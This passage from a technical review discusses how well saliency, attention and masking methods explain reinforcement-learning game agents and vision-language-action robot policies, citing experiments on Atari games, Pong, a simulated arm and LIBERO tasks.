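As intended, SARFA ignores a piece that affects all moves equally. The penalty for disturbing the other moves is small in this example, since the last score would be 0.58 without it. The penalty itself is also debatable, because if a pawn is the only thing that makes the second move worse than the first, it is part of why the agent chose the first.

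Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. The players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, 72.41% with SARFA's maps, 40.84% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with maps from the method of Iyer and colleagues. The paper's text describes this last method as slightly better than no map, which contradicts these figures. SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles.

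These results show that the maps point to pieces that matter for solving the puzzle. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that agreement with experts measures whether a map matches human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's. SARFA also cannot highlight an empty square, because there is no piece to remove, even though an open line is often the reason for a chess move. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that scoring pieces one at a time can miss combinations.

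### Deletion and insertion

Researchers commonly use deletion and insertion to test a saliency map without relying on human judgement. In deletion, they remove pixels from the frame, starting with the brightest (most important) on the map, and after each step record the agent's probability of choosing its original action. In insertion, they start with a blank or blurred frame and restore the pixels in the same order, again recording the probability. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The area under the probability curve summarises each test, and should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

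Huber and colleagues used insertion to compare five ways of making saliency maps on agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They left out deletion because it is too similar to how these methods make their maps in the first place. The five methods were:

- *Occlusion Sensitivity*, which covers one square at a time
- *Noise Sensitivity*, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues
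- *SARFA*
- *RISE*, which averages the effects of many random masks
- *LIME*, which hides groups of similar neighbouring pixels and fits a simple model to the results

The test was run with the hidden pixels filled with black and again with random noise. It measured both the Q-value of the chosen action and the action's advantage, which is how much that Q-value exceeds the state's overall value.

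No method did well in all four versions. SARFA was generally best for the advantage with black fill, and Occlusion Sensitivity did very well for the Q-value with black fill. In Ms. Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity scored 3.08 on the Q-value test with black fill, against 0.53 for random maps. With noise fill it scored 0.54, worse than the 0.85 for random maps. When Huber and colleagues made the maps with grey squares instead of black ones, the noise-fill score rose to 2.98 and the black-fill score dropped to about the level of random maps. These maps therefore show how the agent responds to one kind of masking and may not predict its response to another.

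The score of 3.08 is itself strange. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the value for the complete frame, so every curve ends at 1. An area of 3.08 under such a curve implies that the agent often valued partly restored frames far more highly than the complete one. That looks more like the agent misjudging odd images than a sign of a good map.

The main weakness of deletion and insertion is that a partly hidden game frame is unfamiliar to the agent, like the corridor with everything blanked out except a door, so the agent may be responding to the masking itself. Blurring reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the agent never saw blurred patches in training either.

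### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so the first classifier failed mainly because the images were unlike its training data.

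ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the deleted pixels probably contained important information. Three basic gradient methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

The obvious objection is that the new network is not the one the map was meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy after retraining still makes it very likely that the original network used the deleted pixels. Their own demonstration on artificial data shows what can go wrong. Each example had 16 features,

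$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label depended only on the sign of $z$. Since $\mathbf a$ was zero except in its first four entries, only four features contained any information about the label. Hooker and colleagues deleted the other twelve first. A linear model's accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until the four informative features began to go. They took this as evidence that deletion without retraining gives the wrong answer.

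But the twelve features did matter to the original model. They contain the noise $\eta$, which also affects the four informative features, so a model can use them to cancel it. The least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf a-\frac{\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf a}{\|\mathbf d\|^2+0.01}\,\mathbf d$$

which is generally nonzero for all 16 features. Deletion correctly showed that this model needed the twelve features, and ROAR correctly showed that a new model could manage without them. The same would happen with the robot at the junction. If it steers by the door, a robot retrained without doors may learn to use the floor stripe and turn left just as reliably, although that says nothing about what the first robot used.

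Another problem with ROAR is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. For example, if the deleted pixels exactly cover a bird, the network can still use the shape of the hole to recognize it.

The other problem is that ROAR gives better scores to blurry maps. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, but in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) it improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes the deleted pixels clump together, and clumped deletions destroy more information than scattered ones. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 71.0% accuracy when half the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28.2% when a randomly placed rectangle of the same area was deleted. A variant called ROAD, designed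 to reduce the influence of mask shape, had the same bias.

### Randomising the network

A more basic test checks whether the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps before and after replacing a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If a map hardly changes in these comparisons, it cannot explain what the network learned.

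Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using a network.

Attention maps cannot pass the first stage of this check. Randomising the layers after an attention layer doesn't change its attention weights for the same input and memory, so the map would look the same even if a random output layer were choosing the actions.

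Huber and colleagues applied the weight check to their Atari agents, using 1,000 states from each game. Most methods produced quite different maps after the weights were randomised. LIME failed on one of three similarity measures, probably because it divides a frame into the same pixel groups each time and the measure picks up their edges. Noise Sensitivity failed more seriously, because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised.

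A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that blurring causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ the weights of a linear output layer with $m$ actions. The score is $\frac12\|W\Delta h\|^2$. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is

$$\tfrac12\,m\sigma^2\|\Delta h\|^2$$

The map then still shows where blurring disturbs the hidden layer, regardless of which actions the disturbance favours. When Huber and colleagues changed the formula to measure only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. These results support Puri and colleagues' criticism of adding up changes over all actions.

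Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail the check because of the task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so its map will be similar to the trained network's. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on this task because it highlighted the correct object for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

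Criticism has continued in papers such as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), but researchers still use the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses it without one of the original similarity measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld's results cast some doubt on whether passing is necessary, at least when maps are judged on a single task. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map can depend on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong things.

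### VisionMask, an explainer trained with masks

The methods so far apply a fixed formula. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, instead trained a second network, VisionMask, to draw the maps. It takes a frame $s$ and produces a mask $m_i$ for every possible action $i$, with values between 0 and 1. The mask keeps some parts of the frame and replaces the rest with a background fill $r$:

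$$s_i=s\odot m_i+r\odot(1-m_i)$$

The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then processes the masked frame. Let $z_{ij}$ be its logit for action $j$ when it sees the frame masked for action $i$, and let $a$ be the action it chose on the full frame. Apart from a constant factor, the main part of the training loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}}-\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

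The first term is small if the agent still prefers $a$ when it sees the frame masked for $a$. The second, which is the contrastive part of the method, is small if the masks for other actions make the agent less likely to choose $a$. Another term trains the masks so that the discarded parts of the frame give the agent no clear preference between actions. A final term pushes the average mask value towards a chosen target, because otherwise VisionMask could succeed by keeping the whole frame.

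Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask in six environments with LIME, RISE, SARFA, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and Explainer, an earlier trained method for image classifiers. They measured faithfulness by accuracy, which is the percentage of frames on which the agent chooses the same action after masking, and by the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. Each cell gives VisionMask's score, then the best score among the five baselines.

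| Environment | Accuracy (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 / 92.2 | 20.4 / 18.9 | 67.6 / 49.0 |
| Enduro | 98.7 / 90.3 | 32.9 / 33.3 | 41.2 / 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 / 95.3 | 6.4 / 7.6 | 34.3 / 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 / 97.6 | 17.0 / 18.8 | 62.8 / 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 / 84.2 | 14.2 / 14.4 | 18.1 / 17.6 |
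| Highway driving | 98.1 / 97.6 | 19.8 / 20.0 | 25.8 / 25.6 |

VisionMask had the best score in 17 of the 18 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. In a user study, 63 people saw nine of its maps, and over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. The participants saw no maps from other methods, and their answers show only whether they felt the maps helped.

The accuracy scores are weak evidence of faithfulness because VisionMask was trained on almost the same test. Its loss rewards masks that preserve the agent's action, and accuracy measures how often they do so, using the same masking formula. Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy on frames held out from training, so the scores show that VisionMask learned to produce such masks for new frames. But it may have learned which fragments of a frame trigger "jump" when everything else is missing, and the agent may have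 jumped for another reason when it saw the full frame. The comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because their importance scores were not designed to be used as masks. The blurring method's accuracy was only 16.9% in Super Mario Bros.

Deletion and insertion are somewhat more independent, because VisionMask did not train on gradual changes in order of brightness. Both still use partly hidden frames, which VisionMask, unlike the formula-based methods, trained on extensively. Explainer is the fairest comparison because it also learns from masked images, and VisionMask beat it on all three measures in every environment. That supports the contrastive training, but VisionMask may still have scored higher because it handles masked frames better.

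In a few examples, Zuo and colleagues also removed an object that VisionMask had highlighted. When they removed a piranha plant in front of Mario, he jumped right instead of moving left. These examples are closer to a test of the agent's reasons, since most of the scene stays intact, but there are too few of them to show how often the maps are right. Testing VisionMask on agents trained on planted hint pixels would be fairer, because the experimenter would know in advance what its maps should highlight.

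## Evidence from changing the game

Blurring part of a frame changes what an agent sees without changing the game's state, so the agent has to respond to an image the game would never render. An experimenter who can edit that state can instead move an object, let the game render the new frame, and watch what the agent does. The new frame has ordinary colours and edges, and later frames are consistent with it.

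Changing the game is also a better way than blurring pixels to test the explanations people draw from maps. For example, "the agent aims at the gap in the bricks" is a claim about objects and behaviour. It predicts that the agent will aim somewhere else if the gap moves, but makes no clear prediction about what the agent will do if a few pixels are blurred.

A frame the game can draw may still be unfamiliar to the agent. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Amidar, a maze game where the player earns points by travelling along every line segment while avoiding five enemies. They started the game from states that no sequence of moves could produce. In one example, they filled in a single segment before play began. This left the agent less to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth. On boards with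 a few segments filled in, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment. A new agent trained on such boards earned 77% of the normal reward, so the boards themselves were not much harder.

A lower score after a change to the game doesn't show which explanation of the agent's behaviour was wrong. The result is more informative if the agent responds in a specific way that the explanation predicted, or if an unrelated change of similar size has no effect.

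### Three kinds of intervention

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) classifies interventions by what they change. The second-to-last column refers to the human concept used in the explanation, such as a tunnel or an approaching enemy.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
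| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the board across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

Blurring and masking are mostly distortions. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes relevant things besides its target, like a finger that presses two keys at once.

The class of an intervention can depend on the explanation. Sliding the bricks in Breakout sideways preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle. The change is semantics-preserving for an explanation that mentions only the tunnel, and fat-hand for one that also mentions the distance. The experimenter therefore has to write down the explanation first, and Atrey and colleagues offer a template for doing so:

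$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\text{ are salient}\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation } R\}\text{, resulting in }\{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

Filling in the template separates what the map shows ($X$) from what a viewer infers about the network ($R$) and about its actions ($B$). *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Ortega, 2021) proposes a similar procedure for agents of any design. Analysts intervene on a trained agent in a simulator, write their assumptions as causal models, and check the models against the recorded behaviour.

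### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed how researchers were using saliency maps of agents. Of 90 papers that cited the main methods, 11 used the maps to make claims about an agent. These papers made 46 such claims, all of which treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on.

| Type of map | Claims | Offered an explanation of behaviour | Backed by a further experiment |
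|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Two of the three experiments changed the scene. In one, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. In another, they turned a formation of Space Invaders ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left. In the third, they ran a Seaquest agent several times and found that it usually died from lack of oxygen, as its maps had suggested.

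None of the nine claims from attention maps had such support, including the claims about planning and tripwires in Mott and colleagues' Atari agent. Zero may be slightly too low, since the fish they pasted into Seaquest arguably supports one of the nine claims, that the agent attends to objects relevant to the game. The survey is also narrower than its 46 claims make it seem, because all of them concern Atari games and 17 come from a single paper.

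Some claims were too vague to test as written. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how to falsify this, but a more modest version is testable. An experimenter could put first a diver and then an enemy in the same place, and check whether the agent fires at both equally often.

Such experiments have become fairly easy. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders in *Toybox* so that an experimenter can pause a game, edit its state and resume play. Each of their experiments took fewer than 200 lines of code. In one, they removed two of the three shields in Space Invaders to see whether the agent would shelter under the remaining one more often, but it kept spending its time in the same places.

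### The Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test three explanations they had formed while watching saliency maps. The agents were ordinary convolutional networks without memory, all trained with the A2C algorithm.

The best known of the three explanations concerns Breakout. A player who clears a column of bricks opens a tunnel, which lets the ball bounce above the wall and destroy many bricks quickly. Trained agents often do this, and the saliency map highlights the tunnel. The explanation, written in the template, is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball towards it.

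If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, moving the bricks sideways should have moved the bright spot on the saliency map with the tunnel and left it about as bright. Instead, the spot became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and, separately, mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together. Neither change restored the original pattern. The researchers concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location, so the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

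This experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour directly, with an agent trained by a different algorithm. For each brick, they removed every other brick in its column, so that one more hit would finish a tunnel, and recorded how long the agent took to hit the remaining brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have been about as fast on the left as on the right. This agent was very quick in one central column, a little slower in the column to its left and in part of the upper left, and about equally slow everywhere else. It hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like, so its tunnels were probably a by-product of that habit.

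### The Amidar score

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues proposed that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route, since the game is deterministic and the score rises the same way each time. If so, changing the displayed score should disrupt the route, and the score's saliency should change along with the agent's performance.

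They altered the score in four ways and followed 50 games with each alteration for 1,000 steps. They correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency, which they measured by masking objects.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |
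| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |

Reward fell under all four interventions, by more in some than in others, often because the agent died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues inferred that saliency does not determine behaviour, because the agent's performance varied while the maps stayed similar.

The correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Only one is statistically significant according to the paper's text, but three are according to its table. The researchers calculated the p-values as if successive steps of a game were independent, which overstates the evidence. After an early death, they also held the reward constant and set saliency to zero, which could itself produce some correlation.

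More importantly, changing the score harmed the agent's play, so the bright area on the map did matter. But the map didn't show what the agent used the score for or which changes would do the most damage.

### The Amidar enemies

The third explanation was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. If so, enemies should become more salient as they approach. Atrey and colleagues first checked this in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away.

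With object masking, saliency showed no consistent relation to distance in ordinary play, and moving the enemies had almost no effect (correlations between −0.06 and 0.04). The researchers concluded that the pattern they thought they saw was spurious. They report the same for the other two types of map, but with blurring, all five enemies were more salient in ordinary play when they were closer (correlations from −0.19 to −0.32). When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed this relation.

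The results for blurring are a better argument for intervention than the ones the paper emphasises. Nearby enemies did tend to be brighter in those maps, but a viewer would have been wrong to think that distance was generally the reason. Enemies in Amidar move in fixed loops, so their distance from the player may coincide with a particular place or moment in the game.

A behavioural test by Tosch and colleagues also counts against the explanation. They replaced the enemies' fixed loops with other movement rules and started the enemies close to the player. The agent survived surprisingly well at first, but only by using its limited supply of jumps. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies followed their usual loops. It had apparently memorised their paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

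### Right pixels, wrong explanation

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory, meaning that a map can suggest an explanation but cannot establish it. All three of their explanations seemed reasonable, but none held up as stated when tested. The evidence covers only three types of saliency map, two games and one type of agent.

The experiments included no attention maps, although nine of the claims in the paper's survey were based on them. The paper's warning applies to attention maps too, because they don't show what the agent uses an object for. It is unknown how often explanations drawn from attention maps would fail. The experiments would also be harder to run on agents with memory, such as that of Mott and colleagues, because the effects of one intervention can carry over into the next. Making only one change per game would avoid this.

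The case studies also did not show that the maps misreported which pixels mattered. The Breakout test assumes that saliency should stay the same when the tunnel moves, but this is true only if the agent responds to tunnels wherever they are. If it responds to a tunnel in one place and not in another, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The failed prediction is therefore evidence against the explanation that the agent responds to tunnels in general, not against the map. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered.

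Pong provides a clearer example of an accurate map that supports a wrong explanation. In the standard game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and saliency maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the opponent invisible while leaving it in the game, and the agent could no longer catch the ball. According to Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the agent had been using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. The map correctly highlighted that paddle, but a viewer would probably assume that the agent was watching it to get the ball past the opponent.

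Hiding the opponent changes the image, so Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This version should be no harder for a person, but agents played worse in it too. The researchers had also built a different kind of agent, which chooses actions using a list of named objects and relations. Removing the relation between the two paddles from that list fixed the problem, which is good evidence that reliance on the opponent was the cause.

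Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to 17 Atari games, and every type of agent they tested scored lower overall on the altered versions. To check whether the changes made the games harder, they had 128 people play 15 games and a variation of each. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced many of these variations, had found that human scores rose in all the tested variations except one in Boxing. The comparison with people rules out difficulty as the main reason for the agents' losses. It does not show that each loss came from a particular shortcut, because unfamiliar states alone could also have made the agents fail, as in Amidar.

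### Adding up saliency by object

Saulières notes that most experiments on saliency maps for agents have used Atari games. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Beylier, Selder and colleagues used Atari games, a custom version of Pong and a simulated human body. They also tried to answer the criticism that people interpret the maps subjectively and rarely test their interpretations.

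The measure is called an attention profile, but it is made from saliency maps, and the networks have no attention layers. Its main version uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the neurons in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the output's relevance.
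2. Trace each of these neurons back to the input, which gives every pixel a relevance score.
3. Add up the scores of the pixels that belong to each object, such as the ball.
4. Weight the totals by the relevance of each neuron, add them together, and average over a set of 50 inputs.

In symbols, the profile value of object $o$ is

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o}R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

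where $X$ is the set of inputs, $S$ the selected neurons, $R_k$ the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $P_o$ the pixels of the object. Suppose only two neurons matter, with relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball receives half of the first neuron's relevance and a quarter of the second's. The ball's value is then $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.25=0.4$.

Beylier and colleagues used the same inputs to compute profiles throughout training, so any change in a profile must come from changes in the network, not from the agent reaching different parts of the game. Profiles are also numerical, so researchers can compare them across many agents, which is much less subjective than looking at a few chosen frames.

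### Bricks and robustness in Breakout

In the Atari experiments, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted relevance from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle, before their scores rose noticeably. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to estimate the value of each action, but stayed at about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

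If these profiles are right, changing the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, those agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so unfamiliar colours alone can't explain the failures.

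The learning algorithm could still cause the profile and the fragility separately. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it during training, so the researchers varied the buffer's size. In DQN agents, larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60% and made the agents more sensitive to recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This strengthens the evidence that the profile and robustness are linked, although buffer size could also affect each separately.

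This check tests whether highlighted pixels matter more than others, which the case studies of Atrey and colleagues did not do. It doesn't show what the agents used the bricks for, so it would not have settled the argument about tunnels.

### Two balls in Pong

The custom Pong game had three versions. The first had the usual single ball, and the second added another ball that earned no reward. In the third, the agent also gained a point for hitting the added ball and lost one for missing it. Agents' profiles favoured the original ball when the added ball was unrewarded, but favoured the added ball when both were rewarded.

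To check this against behaviour, the researchers sent both balls towards the agent so that it could reach only one. An earlier paper, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), describes the test in more detail. Both balls arrived at the same moment, farther apart than the length of the paddle, in 100 trials with different starting positions and speeds. Agents tended to hit whichever ball had the larger share in their profile. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes hit it.

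This is good evidence that the profile reflects a preference in behaviour, but it is less clear how the agents told the balls apart. Swapping the balls' colours in training produced the same pattern, but the agents saw the game in grey, where the two colours are almost the same shade (about 236 and 226 out of 255 under the usual conversion). The opponent's paddle always stayed level with the original ball, so an agent could have identified that ball by the paddle's height, much as agents do in ordinary Pong. Moving the opponent level with the second ball would test this.

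### Buttons and a simulated arm

The third set of experiments used a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The agent received images and information about the arm, such as joint angles and speeds (proprioception). In one task it used a joystick to park a toy car. Relevance shifted towards proprioception while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, then towards vision as it learned to park.

In the other task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The agent's profile favoured proprioception over vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had memorised the buttons' positions, which never changed. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random, and the buttons received significantly more relevance in these agents' profiles ($p=0.009$).

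This result is much weaker than the one in Breakout. The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the others, so they had mostly failed to learn the task. Repeating the comparison with gradients gave a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive. The experiment also studies new networks instead of the original one, as does retraining an image classifier on damaged photographs. A direct test would train an agent with fixed buttons, then move them and see whether it still pressed the old positions.

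### How far the profiles answer the criticism

The complaint about untested claims mostly does not apply to the profiles in Breakout and Pong, because the researchers chose the objects in advance, compared many agents and checked the profiles against behaviour. The main patterns also appeared with gradients, smoothed gradients and blurring, though the shares varied.

Because a profile adds up pixels, an object can receive more relevance just by being large. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share rose even in untrained agents. The figures of 60% and 20% for the bricks are comparable because they come from the same frames, but a larger share for the bricks than for the ball would not prove that the bricks matter more. The researchers preferred relevance propagation partly because it assigns more of its total to objects, whereas the other methods assign over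 60% to the background in the custom Pong game. Concentrating on objects makes a map easier to read but doesn't make it more faithful.

A profile also leaves out relations between objects. If the ball and the opponent's paddle both have large shares, the agent could be judging the ball's height from the paddle or trying to hit the ball past it. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that distances and speeds are hard to label, but most of the explanations that failed in Breakout, Amidar and Pong were about such relations. Because a profile averages over many inputs, it describes an agent's general tendencies and can't explain why the agent made a particular move.

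## Evidence from vision-language models and robots

Most of the agents in the game experiments were small networks, each trained on one game. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which start from a large model trained on images and text and then learn to move by imitating demonstrations. The user gives the robot an instruction in words, so an explanation of a movement has to cover both the camera images and the instruction.

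### From image patches and words to movement

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout of a vision-language-action model. A vision encoder turns each patch of the camera image into a token. These tokens and the instruction's tokens form one sequence, which passes through a large transformer (the backbone), where words and patches can exchange information. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, then generates a movement one token at a time, as a language model generates text.

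Other models have a separate network for movement, called the action expert. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, explain how this works in $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Training mixes a demonstrated movement $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The action expert takes the mixture, the value of $t$ and the backbone's activity as input, and learns to predict $x_1-x_0$, the direction from noise to movement. To produce a plan, it starts with pure noise and repeatedly adjusts it a little in the predicted direction. In one version of $\pi_{0.5}$, a plan has 16 steps of eight numbers each (seven joint angles and the gripper), and the robot carries out the first eight steps before planning again.

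An attention map can come from the vision encoder, the backbone or the action expert. In the vision encoder, image patches attend only to other patches, so the map is the same whether the instruction mentions the cup or the plate. In the backbone, the map can show which patches a word draws on. The action expert's attention is closest to the movement, but by then each patch's token has mixed with other tokens over many layers.

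### Maps that light up the background

Kachaev and colleagues compared attention maps from the middle layers of several backbones. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, attended to the object named in the text. OpenVLA's maps were diffuse and often highlighted the background or the wrong object. They concluded that training OpenVLA to move a robot had damaged its visual understanding.

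The maps are examples judged by eye, and OpenVLA wasn't built from Qwen2.5-VL, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of robot training. Bright background patches may also be attention sinks that hold information about the whole scene. Kachaev and colleagues then trained OpenVLA to keep its visual representations close to those of a general vision model. Its maps became sharper and its performance in unfamiliar scenes improved by up to 10% in relative terms, but the training could have caused the two improvements separately.

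Changing the background is a more direct test. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the scenes of LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. With new textures on the walls and table, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 25.3%, while that of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, fell only from 97.1% to 92.4%. OpenVLA therefore depends on the background in some way. But it did even worse with new lighting (4.4%) or a moved camera (1.1%), so it may be fragile in general rather than particularly reliant on the patches its attention maps highlight.

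### Taking away the picture or the instruction

Fei and colleagues report that such models' success rates fell to nearly zero when all cameras showed black frames. With only the outside camera blacked out and the robot's wrist camera still working, three models succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, cite Fei and colleagues, among others, when they write that these models produce similar movements even with vision completely masked.

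The two statements are compatible, because an arm can follow roughly its usual path and still miss the object. Fei and colleagues conclude that some models repeat a memorised trajectory, but their other tests are better evidence for this. Adding distracting objects did little harm to several models, whereas moving the target object did a lot. When the researchers changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, models still tended to go for the soup. This resembles the robot that uses a door only to recognise the junction where it always turns left. Such a policy fails without its cameras, but it doesn't use them to work out where to go.

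The effect of masking part of an image again depends on what fills the masked area. *VLA-Trace* (2026) covered the robot's own arm in the images given to a policy. Average success over ten tasks was 43.3% when background replaced the arm, 83.4% when the arm was blacked out and 96.2% when it was turned into a mosaic. Blacking out the background instead gave an average of 89.0%, but success on one task fell to 36%, so an average can hide a task that depends heavily on the background.

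Instructions affect behavior much more in some tasks than in others. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave $\pi_{0.5}$ an empty instruction. Its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene mostly reveals the goal, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the same scene allows several goals. When told not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a linear probe could distinguish the types of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model with language input, so this is another case where information is present but has little effect on what the agent does.

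*LangForce* (2026) trained a model without instructions and found that it succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks, against 47.8% for a model trained with them. Like retraining an image classifier on damaged photographs, this shows that the instructions were mostly redundant for these tasks, but not that the model trained with instructions ignored them.

### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues proposed the Interventional Significance Score, a saliency map for robot policies that is calculated for a given moment. To handle continuous movements, it adapts RISE, the random-mask method that Huber and colleagues tested on Atari agents.

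1. Record the action $a^*$ that the policy chooses for the intact images.
2. Generate 100 random masks on a coarse 7 by 7 grid and enlarge them to the size of the image. Each cell has a probability $p=0.3$ of staying visible.
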